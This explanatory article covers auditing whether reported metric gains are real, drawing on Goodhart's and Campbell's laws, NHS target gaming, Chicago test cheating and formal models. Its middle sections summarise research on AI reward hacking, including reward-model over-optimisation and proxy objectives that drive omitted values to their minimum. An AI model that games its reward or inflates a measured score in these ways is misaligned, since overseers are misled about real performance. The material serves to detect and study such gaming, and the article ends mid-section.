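# Auditing whether an automated system's reported gains are real

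## How a reported figure can rise without real improvement

An audit of an automated system's reported gains checks whether a rise in the figure used to judge the system matches a rise in what the organisation wanted from it. Companies, hospitals and public agencies now use software for a good deal of work that people used to do, such as answering customers' questions, reading scans or writing computer code. They usually judge the result by one or two figures, such as a test score, the share of cases resolved or the number of hours saved. These figures are easy to produce and to compare from month to month, but they can rise when nothing has improved. The system, or the people around it, may have found a way to raise the figure without doing the work any better. Staff may be making up for the system's faults without anyone recording it, or the burden may have shifted to a place where nobody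 measures it. The problem is older than computing, and some of the best-known writing on it concerns police statistics, schools and central banking.

### The terms

The *headline metric* is the single reported figure people use to judge a system's success. The *target outcome* is what that metric should represent, such as a solved problem or a patient who gets better. The metric can easily diverge from the outcome, partly because organisations tend to build metrics from whatever data they already have. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) gives the example of the h-index, which scores scientists by how often others cite their papers. The physicist who proposed it recommended it as easy to compute from an existing database, and Manheim thinks the availability of the data largely determined the choice.

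Sometimes the people in charge choose a measure without agreeing on a target outcome. One manager wants cheaper customer support, another wants satisfied customers, and both accept "queries resolved" as a compromise. An auditor has nothing definite to compare the figure with, and has to get the target outcome written down before testing anything.

*Gaming* means that a person or machine raises the metric in ways that do not serve the target outcome. When an AI system earns the score without doing the intended task, it is usually called *reward hacking*. Gaming need not involve a lie or a broken rule. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes the number of questions each student asks part of the grade. The students do as they were told, but they now ask questions for the sake of the grade, including questions that get in the way of learning.

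A *workaround* is a departure from the prescribed procedure that lets people get their work done despite an obstacle in the system. Suppose a support agent cannot reopen a closed ticket in the software, and files a new one under another heading to get a customer's refund through. The workaround helps the target outcome, because the customer gets the money, but it leaves a misleading record in which the first ticket still stands as resolved and the refund looks like an unrelated query. An auditor who treated every departure from procedure as misconduct would blame the agent for the only step that got the customer a refund.

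*Compensating behaviour* is extra work, extra caution or reduced care that people adopt in response to a system and that changes its apparent performance. Unlike a workaround, it can stay within the rules. Staff who correct a system's drafts before anyone scores them make the system look better than it is. The same may happen, at least for a while, when staff trust the system and stop checking its output, because the errors they miss are not counted.

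Finally, an *unmeasured side effect* is a harm or benefit of the system that no reported figure measures. It can arise when everyone behaves as usual, but it can also be a by-product of gaming. For example, ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* reports that English hospitals cancelled scheduled operations while they put extra staff into emergency departments for the period that counted towards a target.

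| | Who acts | Intent to mislead | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | The people whom the metric judges, or the system itself | Common among people, but not necessary | On those who needed the target outcome, and on anyone who relies on the figure |
| Workaround | Front-line staff or users | Rare; the aim is to get the job done | On the person who takes the detour, and on the accuracy of the records |
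| Compensating behaviour | People who work with the system or depend on it | Rare; some do not notice that they are doing it | On those who put in the extra work or, where care has slackened, on those whom the errors reach |
| Unmeasured side effect | Nobody in particular | None needed | On people or budgets outside the reported figures (some side effects are benefits) |

The rows overlap. The agent's new ticket is a workaround, but it is also compensating behaviour if colleagues do the same thing every day to make up for the software's mistakes. Intent is the hardest column to fill in because activity records list people's actions but seldom their reasons.

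### An invented example

In this invented example, a support centre handles 10,000 queries a month. Its headline metric is the automated resolution rate, which is the share of queries that the software closes as resolved without passing them to a person in the same queue. The centre's goal is for the software to solve the customer's problem. After an upgrade, the rate rises from 60% to 80%, or from 6,000 queries a month to 8,000. An auditor breaks down the 2,000 extra resolutions.

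| What happened | Queries | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The customer stopped replying and the software closed the query on a timer | 700 | 7 |
| The customer came back with the same problem on a new ticket | 400 | 4 |
| Staff in another queue finished the work | 300 | 3 |
| The software solved the problem | 600 | 6 |
| Total | 2,000 | 20 |

The real gain is 600 queries, or 6 points instead of 20.

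The subtraction is simple, but getting the numbers for it is less so. Nobody can go to the second month's log and pull out "the 2,000 extra queries", because they are a difference between two monthly totals. The 700, 400 and 300 have to be differences as well. If the timer closed 200 queries in the month before the upgrade and 900 in the month after, timeouts account for 700 of the rise. The auditor is computing

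real gain = change in reported resolutions − change in false resolutions = 2,000 − 1,400 = 600,

and so needs the same breakdown for both months. Someone who looked only at the later month would find 900 timeouts and could not tell how many of them were new. The categories must also exclude one another, since a query that timed out and then came back as a new ticket would otherwise count against the system twice.

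Timeouts are the hardest of these numbers to interpret. In the example, all 700 customers left without an answer, but some real customers who stop replying do so because they have what they needed. If that were true of 200 of the 700, the real gain would be 800 queries, or 8 points. If it were true of all 700, the gain would be 1,300 queries, or 13 points. The only way to find out is to contact a sample of those customers.

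The 700 timeouts make the figure wrong whether or not anyone gamed the metric. They are gaming if a manager shortened the timer to raise the rate, but not if the timer stayed the same and the new software simply led more people to give up. The 300 queries that staff finished elsewhere are compensating behaviour, but they are counted as the software's resolutions. The 400 that came back enter a later month's total as new queries, where the software may close them again and add a second resolution for a problem it has never solved.

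Customers also lose time that isn't recorded anywhere, unlike the staff hours in the second queue, which appear on a payroll. If each of the 1,100 queries that timed out or came back wasted fifteen minutes of a customer's time, the total would be 275 hours a month.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

The resolution rate closely resembles the clearance rate in police work, which is the proportion of crimes that the police count as solved. The American social scientist Donald Campbell used the clearance rate as one of his main illustrations of what he called two "pessimistic laws". *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) argues that the more people use a quantitative indicator in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt" the very activity that it should track. Writers often cite this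 1979 journal version, but Campbell presented a version of the argument in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974 and published it under the same title as an occasional paper in December 1976.

Police clearance rates show both effects. Drawing on fieldwork that Jerome Skolnick published in 1966, Campbell described officers who failed to record citizens' complaints, or postponed recording them until they had solved the crime. This made the rate unreliable, and outsiders could hardly check it because there was no independent record of the complaints. The rate also damaged justice through plea-bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them.

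Another of Campbell's cases is closer to software testing. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, they replied that the agreed goal was a better score on that test. This was true, which is why intent to mislead is a poor definition of gaming. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose that value once the score becomes the goal of the teaching.

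Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he offered his laws as holding at least for the United States. One of his comparisons still helps an auditor decide which figures to suspect. Chicago's vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people there trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas hardly anything political had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote. On this view, how much depends on a figure may matter more than the controls around it.

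Charles Goodhart's statement came from a different kind of failure, the breakdown of a statistical relationship used in monetary policy. In 1970, as an economist at the Bank of England, he helped estimate how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending, since it suggested that interest rates alone could control the quantity of money. The limits were removed in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. In 1972 and 1973, the broad measure of money that the Bank watched most closely grew far faster than incomes and interest rates would have implied. According to Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, the estimated relationship broke down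 within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of rules. He had also noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was nearly always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart's law is that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it as a means of control (as worded in Goodhart, 2006). Goodhart put it in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference and published the papers in 1976, lists this one as containing the first reference to the law. The paper, which reappeared as a chapter in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), is about the troubles of British monetary policy after 1971,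 not performance targets for staff.

Manheim distinguishes Campbell's point from Goodhart's, though the two are often treated as the same. Campbell was looking at people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart noted that an inference about a system stops holding when the system's rules change. In 1972, banks were competing for business under new rules, and the Bank's indicator lost its meaning without anyone having to falsify a return. An auditor's finding of no misconduct therefore does not show that a figure is reliable.

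The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the growth of formal evaluation in British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and adapted the line from a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin. Her example was examination results. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another.

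Her version is the easiest to remember and the broadest in scope, but it is arguably too strong if taken literally. Campbell wrote of degrees ("the more"), Goodhart wrote of a tendency, and in formal models of gaming the damage varies with the conditions. An auditor therefore has to find out how much of a reported gain is real. In the invented support centre, 600 of the 2,000 extra resolutions were real, even though the resolution rate was a target and a poor measure.

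### Outcome checks and process audits

An auditor can investigate this in two ways. An *outcome check* tests whether the target outcome occurred, for instance by phoning a sample of customers a week later to ask whether their problem is gone. A *process audit* examines how the results were produced, rather than the results alone.

An outcome check or a process audit alone would misjudge the support centre. The 300 customers whose queries went to staff in another queue would truthfully say they had got their answer. An outcome check that relied only on customers would therefore count all 300 as resolved by the software, and the auditor would have to trace how each query was handled to see who resolved it. The 700 timeouts may all have followed the written rule, in which case a process audit that tested only for compliance would pass them. The auditor would need an outcome check to find out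 whether those customers got an answer.

Process audits have a further weakness, which Strathern saw in universities, where evaluators examined the institution's provision for education more than the education itself. Strathern later observed in *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000) that such exercises seem to test how productive academics are, while "everyone knows" that they really test how easily the work can be audited. An organisation with tidy logs can likewise do well in a process audit because its work is easy to audit.

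Evidence for both comes in several forms. An auditor at the support centre might look for statistical oddities, such as a cluster of closures at exactly the timer's limit, read the full activity record of individual queries, or have someone independent rescore a sample of transcripts. Sitting with the staff of the second queue for a few days would show what reaches them and how they handle it. If one case had gone badly wrong, a detailed investigation could establish how. Surveys would show what customers and staff believe about the upgrade, and a trial that switched it on for a random half of the customers would measure the difference it makes. Most of these methods would probably miss the 275 hours of customers' time, unless somebody looked for losses outside the centre's own accounts.

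## What theory predicts when a measure is optimised

Economists and computer scientists have built simple mathematical models of what happens when a person or a program maximises a measure. The models leave out most of what goes on in a real organisation, but they show which conditions produce a false gain and, in one case, how large the false part should be.

### Effort follows the reward

In one of the best-known models, from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered how to pay a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They had in mind the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the test.

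In the simplest version, the worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. How tiring the work is depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Pay is a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured output. Only the measured task earns extra pay, so any positive α moves all the effort to it. With α at zero, the worker still works, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly work up to some limit and, within it, do not mind how they divide their time. The employer can therefore ask for a sensible split.

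Suppose a support agent willingly works 40 hours a week, 25 on closing queries and 15 on finding out why the same faults keep coming back. A bonus for each closed query might raise the week to 44 hours, all spent on closing. Even if every closure were genuine, measured work would have risen by 76% but total effort by only 10%, and the agent would have stopped looking into the faults.

Real tasks seldom replace each other so completely. In the general version, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one if an extra hour on the first makes effort on the second harder. If the two tasks help each other, as when an agent has to understand a fault before closing the query, the same reward increases effort on both.

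Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract when the unmeasured work is indispensable, even if the employer can measure the rest well. They pointed to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties while managers of company-owned stores typically got no explicit incentive pay. They argued that a sales bonus would draw managers away from protecting the store's long-term value. The pattern fits the model but doesn't rule out other explanations.

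### Four ways a measure can fail

A measure can also fail when nobody is responding to a reward. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds by mechanism.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when people select on an imperfect measure, because selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. Height correlates with basketball skill, for example, but Manheim observes that the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest.

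*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where nobody has checked the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so anyone who estimates damage from its readings will underestimate it in the worst storms.

In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. For example, a planner uses an accurate model of local wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but builds so many in one area that they alter the wind and the model is no longer accurate.

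*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In the usual example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that such people can act through any of the other three mechanisms. The same pattern in the data may therefore come from dishonesty or ordinary error, and an auditor cannot tell which from the pattern alone.

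### How much of a selected gain is real

To calculate the regressional case, let V be the real improvement from an upgrade and E the error in measuring it, so the reported improvement is M = V + E. Assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero across all the upgrades an organisation might try.

Because E is unrelated to V, the covariance of V with M is just var(V), while the variance of M is var(V) + var(E). Now define

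k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

The quantity V − kM has zero covariance with M, since var(V) − k(var(V) + var(E)) = 0. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence. Knowing M therefore gives no information about V − kM, which has a mean of zero, and it follows that

E[V given M = m] = m · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

If real improvement and measurement error have equal variance, k is one half, so a company that tries twenty versions of its software and keeps one with a measured gain of 10 points should expect a real gain of 5. If the error has only a quarter of the variance of the real improvement, the company should expect 8. In both cases, the rest of the measured gain is expected to be error, even if nobody cheated.

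The formula lowers the estimate but doesn't change the ranking, because a version with a higher score still has a higher expected value. This may be why *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both descriptions are fair, since an organisation cannot remove the error but can allow for it if it knows the two variances.

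Measuring again helps only with some errors. If E reflects which customers happened to write in that month, a second month has a new error, and the expected reading for the chosen version drops from 10 to 5. But if E comes from a fixed flaw in the measure, such as an automated grader that gives longer answers higher scores, the second reading contains the same error and stays near 10, so getting the same score twice doesn't show that it is correct.

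The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Where they are fairly common, an extremely high score is more likely to be the result of a very large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Halving a reported gain is therefore not always cautious enough.

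### What happens to attributes the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the harm caused by optimising an incomplete objective. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a fixed objective that rewards only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world to increase that objective until no further increase is possible.

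If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a better score, so the process would not yet have converged. The robot lowers the omitted attributes because they are the only remaining source of resources.

This need not be disastrous, since the omitted attributes might matter little or have a high minimum. By the main theorem, it is disastrous when, roughly, two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The person's welfare then falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the objective included.

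Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The following figures use their value function and limit, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

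| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. True value rises from 16 to 20, then falls to 14.1, below where it started. It stops falling there only because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero in this version.

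If returns do not diminish, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct objectives for which harm is no longer guaranteed, though it remains possible. If the robot has to hold the omitted attributes constant, and its objective values the rest as the person does, every gain in its score is a real gain. In the example, this constraint would also have blocked the useful rise from 16 to 20, which came from giving up some diversity and well-being.

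The person can also revise the objective as the robot works. This succeeds if the robot wastes nothing, the objective contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the robot moves slowly relative to how often the person revises the objective. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are the scarce attributes, so they belong in the objective. By the midpoint all four attributes are equally scarce, so there is no longer a reason to favour those two.

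An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that passes through an intermediate step on the way to its goal. The step is worth nothing in itself, but the objective credits it with a twentieth of the goal's value. A system that reaches the goal must then wait a long time before it can earn anything again. It gets a higher average score by staying at the intermediate step forever, so it never goes on to the goal. A support centre that gave a little credit for each clarifying question could have the same problem.

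### Hackable measures

A more general test asks whether a measure could ever reward a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, the true one and a stand-in for it that they call a proxy. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and J is the total reward a policy can expect. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

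J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if some switch from one policy to another would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Its score sometimes stays the same when the result improves, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the bedroom 1.5 and the attic 1, even a proxy that counts all three rooms equally is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom,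 worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Such safe simplifications are rare. If the system may choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies the same. If it must choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by adding the technical condition that the policies must differ from one another in more than one direction.

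Nearly every headline metric is hackable by this standard, so finding that a particular metric is hackable is of limited use to an auditor. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs of policies that no system would ever come across. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

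Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. The definition uses a reference policy, which could be the way an organisation works now, and applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to an auditor's question, because it compares the optimised system with the one it replaced.

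### Over-optimisation curves

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, an automated grader that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how the gap between the grader's score and real quality opens as a language model is optimised for that score. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller graders on its preferences, optimised language models against those graders, and checked the results with the gold model.

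They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself step by step. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the small grader's score went on rising. For best-of-n the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the grader. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. Gao and colleagues had proposed the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and then tested it with n up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction.

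The regression formula cannot account for the fall in the gold score. If normal, independent error were the only problem, the gold score would grow more slowly than the grader's but never fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. Larger graders and more training data improved the gold score curve. Penalising movement away from the original model did no more for the gold score than stopping early, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

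The experiment used models from the now-old GPT-3 family, and its standard of truth was another model. Later work has found the same rise and fall well beyond that set-up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found it in 2024 in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as consistent across training methods and model sizes, and reports that it can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

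*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to train several graders and use them together to estimate how uncertain a score is. Choosing the most accurate grader may not be enough, because a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers differs from the quality of a system optimised against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats this distinction as established. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final system on human judgements not used in training.

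### Whether real gains come first

In *Beyond Targets*, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) discuss a study that found gaming of New Zealand's six-hour limit on emergency department stays. They accept the finding but argue that targets tend to bring progress towards the underlying aim, "at least at first". In their view, gaming exaggerates an improvement that was real to begin with. If so, an auditor who finds gaming would be wrong to dismiss the whole gain.

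Much of the theory supports this objection. In the recommendation example, the first stretch of optimisation gains 4 points, and the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments also rose before it fell. But this early success leads people to trust the measure. If an organisation checks its metric against real outcomes only in the first year and finds that they agree, it has tested only the rising part of the curve. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so even a yearly check might come too late.

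Real gains do not always come first. If the recommendation system had started at the midpoint, with all four attributes at 5, optimising revenue and engagement alone would have reduced true value from the first step. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest case, the unmeasured work stops as soon as the bonus begins. A real early gain depends on slack, or on something neglected that the measure happens to reward. A badly run emergency department has plenty of both, but one that was already well run may have very little.

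### What an auditor should look for

Each result points to a different kind of evidence. At the invented support centre, where the headline metric is the automated resolution rate, an auditor could look for the following.

| Result | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Multitask model | Unrewarded work that competes for the same hours, such as tracing recurring faults, and the time staff gave it before and after the bonus |
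| Regression formula | The number of software versions the centre tried before it reported the best one, and the winner's results on new queries |
| Extremal and causal Goodhart | A rate far above the range in which anyone last compared it with solved problems, or a change of rules since then |
| Omitted attributes | Things that customers value, that the rate ignores and that the software can use up, such as their time |
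| Hackability | A feasible change that would raise the rate and solve fewer problems, such as a shorter timer, and any sign that someone made it |
| Over-optimisation curves | Solved problems at several dates, set against the rate on the same dates, to see whether the gap is growing |

For the hackability row, Manheim recommends imagining how people could game a metric before adopting it. An auditor can do the same afterwards to decide which records to request.

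The theory does not provide the numbers needed to audit a particular system. The regression formula requires var(V) and var(E) separately, but the headline metric gives only their sum, so somebody has to measure the real outcome independently for at least a sample of cases. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to their own graders and models, so those values don't indicate where a support centre's curve would peak or whether the centre has already passed that point. A theorem about omitted attributes cannot be used to identify which ones a particular metric leaves out. The models also assume that a true value exists. If managers never agreed on a target outcome, neither V nor the share of the gain that is real has a definite meaning.

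## Statistical checks on the reported figures

Some signs of gaming appear in the reported data, so an auditor can look for them before interviewing anyone or collecting new data. Most of the classic examples come from English health care and Chicago schools, and researchers now run similar checks on AI models' test scores.

### Bunching at a threshold

From 2001, the English health department published yearly "star ratings" of NHS trusts, the bodies that run local hospitals and ambulance services. Managers could lose their jobs over a bad rating. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror". One target was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening ("Category A") calls within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. It became a key target for the ratings in 2002–03, and by the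 end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

When nobody alters the records, the number of ambulance calls falls fairly smoothly with each extra minute of response time. At some ambulance trusts, the number instead spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. The health inspectorate found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes.

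To test for this, an auditor counts the calls in each minute, fits a smooth curve to the minutes well away from the limit, and compares the curve with the counts just inside and outside it. Suppose that out of 500 calls the curve predicts 60 in the eighth minute and 50 in the ninth, but the log shows 85 and 25. The 25 extra calls inside the limit match the 25 missing outside it, which suggests that someone moved them. Those 25 calls add 5 percentage points to the trust's score, and moving every call out of the ninth minute would add only 10, so this trick alone could not explain a rise of 30 points.

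Bunching has innocent causes too. Times in emergency departments also peaked at their four-hour target, though less sharply, and a doctor who hurries to discharge a patient after 3 hours 55 minutes has really shortened the wait. Staff who estimate times also tend to round them. Hamblin and Shuker list opportunistic rounding among the signs of gaming in New Zealand's emergency departments, but people also round when nothing depends on it. An auditor can compare the pile-up at the target with those at other round numbers. The extra cases may also be ones that would once have been faster, because people who used to beat the target have little reason to keep doing so. That would produce an excess just inside the limit without a shortage just outside it.

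### Changed denominators

A percentage can also rise because someone changed the denominator. Suppose an ambulance trust reaches 600 of its 1,000 Category A calls in time, or 60%. If it moves 200 of the late calls to a lower category, it has reached 600 out of 800 and meets the 75% target without any ambulance arriving sooner. Bevan and Hood report that the share of emergency calls in Category A ranged from under 10% to over 50% across trusts, which is hard to explain by differences in illness alone.

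Hospitals also had some choice over whom a target covered and when a wait began to count. Some kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Incident forms recorded that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

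Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* describes a similar problem in public spending, "creative categorization", in which officials put spending under whichever heading looks best. A department that has promised to protect one kind of spending has an incentive to count as much as possible under that heading.

Auditors can recalculate the scores for both periods with the same denominator, such as all emergency calls, and plot the excluded share over time. If exclusions rose along with the score, somebody should be able to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as better triage.

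AI developers also change the set of tasks used to calculate a score, often for good reasons. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults that AI systems try to repair. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's release notes for its model Opus 4.7 describe screening this and related tests for problems the model seemed to have memorised, and leaving those out of the headline numbers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier test, partly because a task's grade could fail to reflect whether the solution was correct. Such changes may make a score more accurate, but the new score can't be used to measure progress since the last report unless someone runs the old system on the new set.

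### Sudden jumps and outside records

A jump in a figure just after an incentive changes is suspicious, but it may have another cause. One common test of government accounts compares the yearly change in debt with the yearly deficit, since a persistent gap can mean hidden spending. Britain's gap rose sharply around 2008. Hood and Piotrowska explain that the government had bought shares in collapsing banks, which added to its debt but not to its deficit. The gap turned negative a few years later as the government recovered the money.

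An independent record of the same events is better evidence. English hospitals reported that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. According to official figures, 139 of 158 hospital trusts saw 90% of patients within four hours in 2002–03, but 69% of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly. By 2004–05, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%.

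Patients may misremember how long they waited, or start counting earlier than the hospital does. But if those errors stay about the same from year to year, they affect the level of the survey figure and not its rise. The eight-point rise between the surveys is therefore evidence of a real improvement, and nobody whose job depended on the target produced the survey figures. This supports the reply by Hamblin and Shuker, who describe gaming as "gilding the lily" of an initial, genuine improvement. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, also found that patients became more satisfied as their time in emergency departments fell, even though more people were using the service.

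A comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom also favours the targets. In March 2003, virtually nobody in England was reported as waiting more than a year for a planned admission, against 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. None of the other three used star ratings. But these figures come from official waiting lists, which some English trusts had altered. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had made inappropriate adjustments affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, some of them through honest mistakes. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

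Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. They call this lack of auditing the "audit hole". Much of the information came from the organisations being assessed. Central units ran some checks for completeness and consistency, but evidence of gaming mostly emerged by chance, and in five of the nine waiting-list cases it emerged only after outsiders applied pressure. Bevan and Hood note that a suspicious reader might think the government preferred not to check, since it also benefited from good figures.

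### Improbable answers in Chicago schools

Chicago's public schools kept a record of every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardized test from 1993 to 2000. Jacob and Levitt (2003) used this record in *Rotten Apples* to look for teachers and administrators who had changed answer sheets or given pupils the answers.

Their first indicator relies on the fact that pupils do not keep a gain they never made. They ranked each class's average gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

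SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)².

A class whose gain ranks 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores about 1.8. If a good teacher produced the first gain and the pupils then make average progress, the class scores only about 1.15.

The second indicator uses the answers themselves. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, based on the pupil's background and other test scores. For each class, they measured four things: the least likely block of identical answers, how closely the pupils' answers agreed overall, whether the agreement was concentrated on certain questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones. They ranked the classes on each measure and added the squared ranks.

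Honest classes sometimes have suspicious answers or extreme score swings by chance, but the two are only weakly related among classes whose answers look ordinary. Jacob and Levitt used that weak relationship to predict how many of the classes with the most suspicious answers would have extreme score swings, then compared the prediction with the actual number. From the excess, they estimated that cheating took place in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year, depending on the cutoffs. The estimate assumes that, without cheating, the same relationship would have held among the classes with the most suspicious answers.

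The true rate of cheating was probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to imitate cheating, their method caught it only 4% of the time if they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, and less than 60% of the time if they corrected six answers for half the class. They also simulated a very good teacher whose pupils gained as much as those in the second case, and the method wrongly flagged that teacher only 2% of the time.

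In 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt test the method on new cases. They helped select 117 classes, which specially trained staff retested under close control a few weeks after the original test (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). The reading results below are in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

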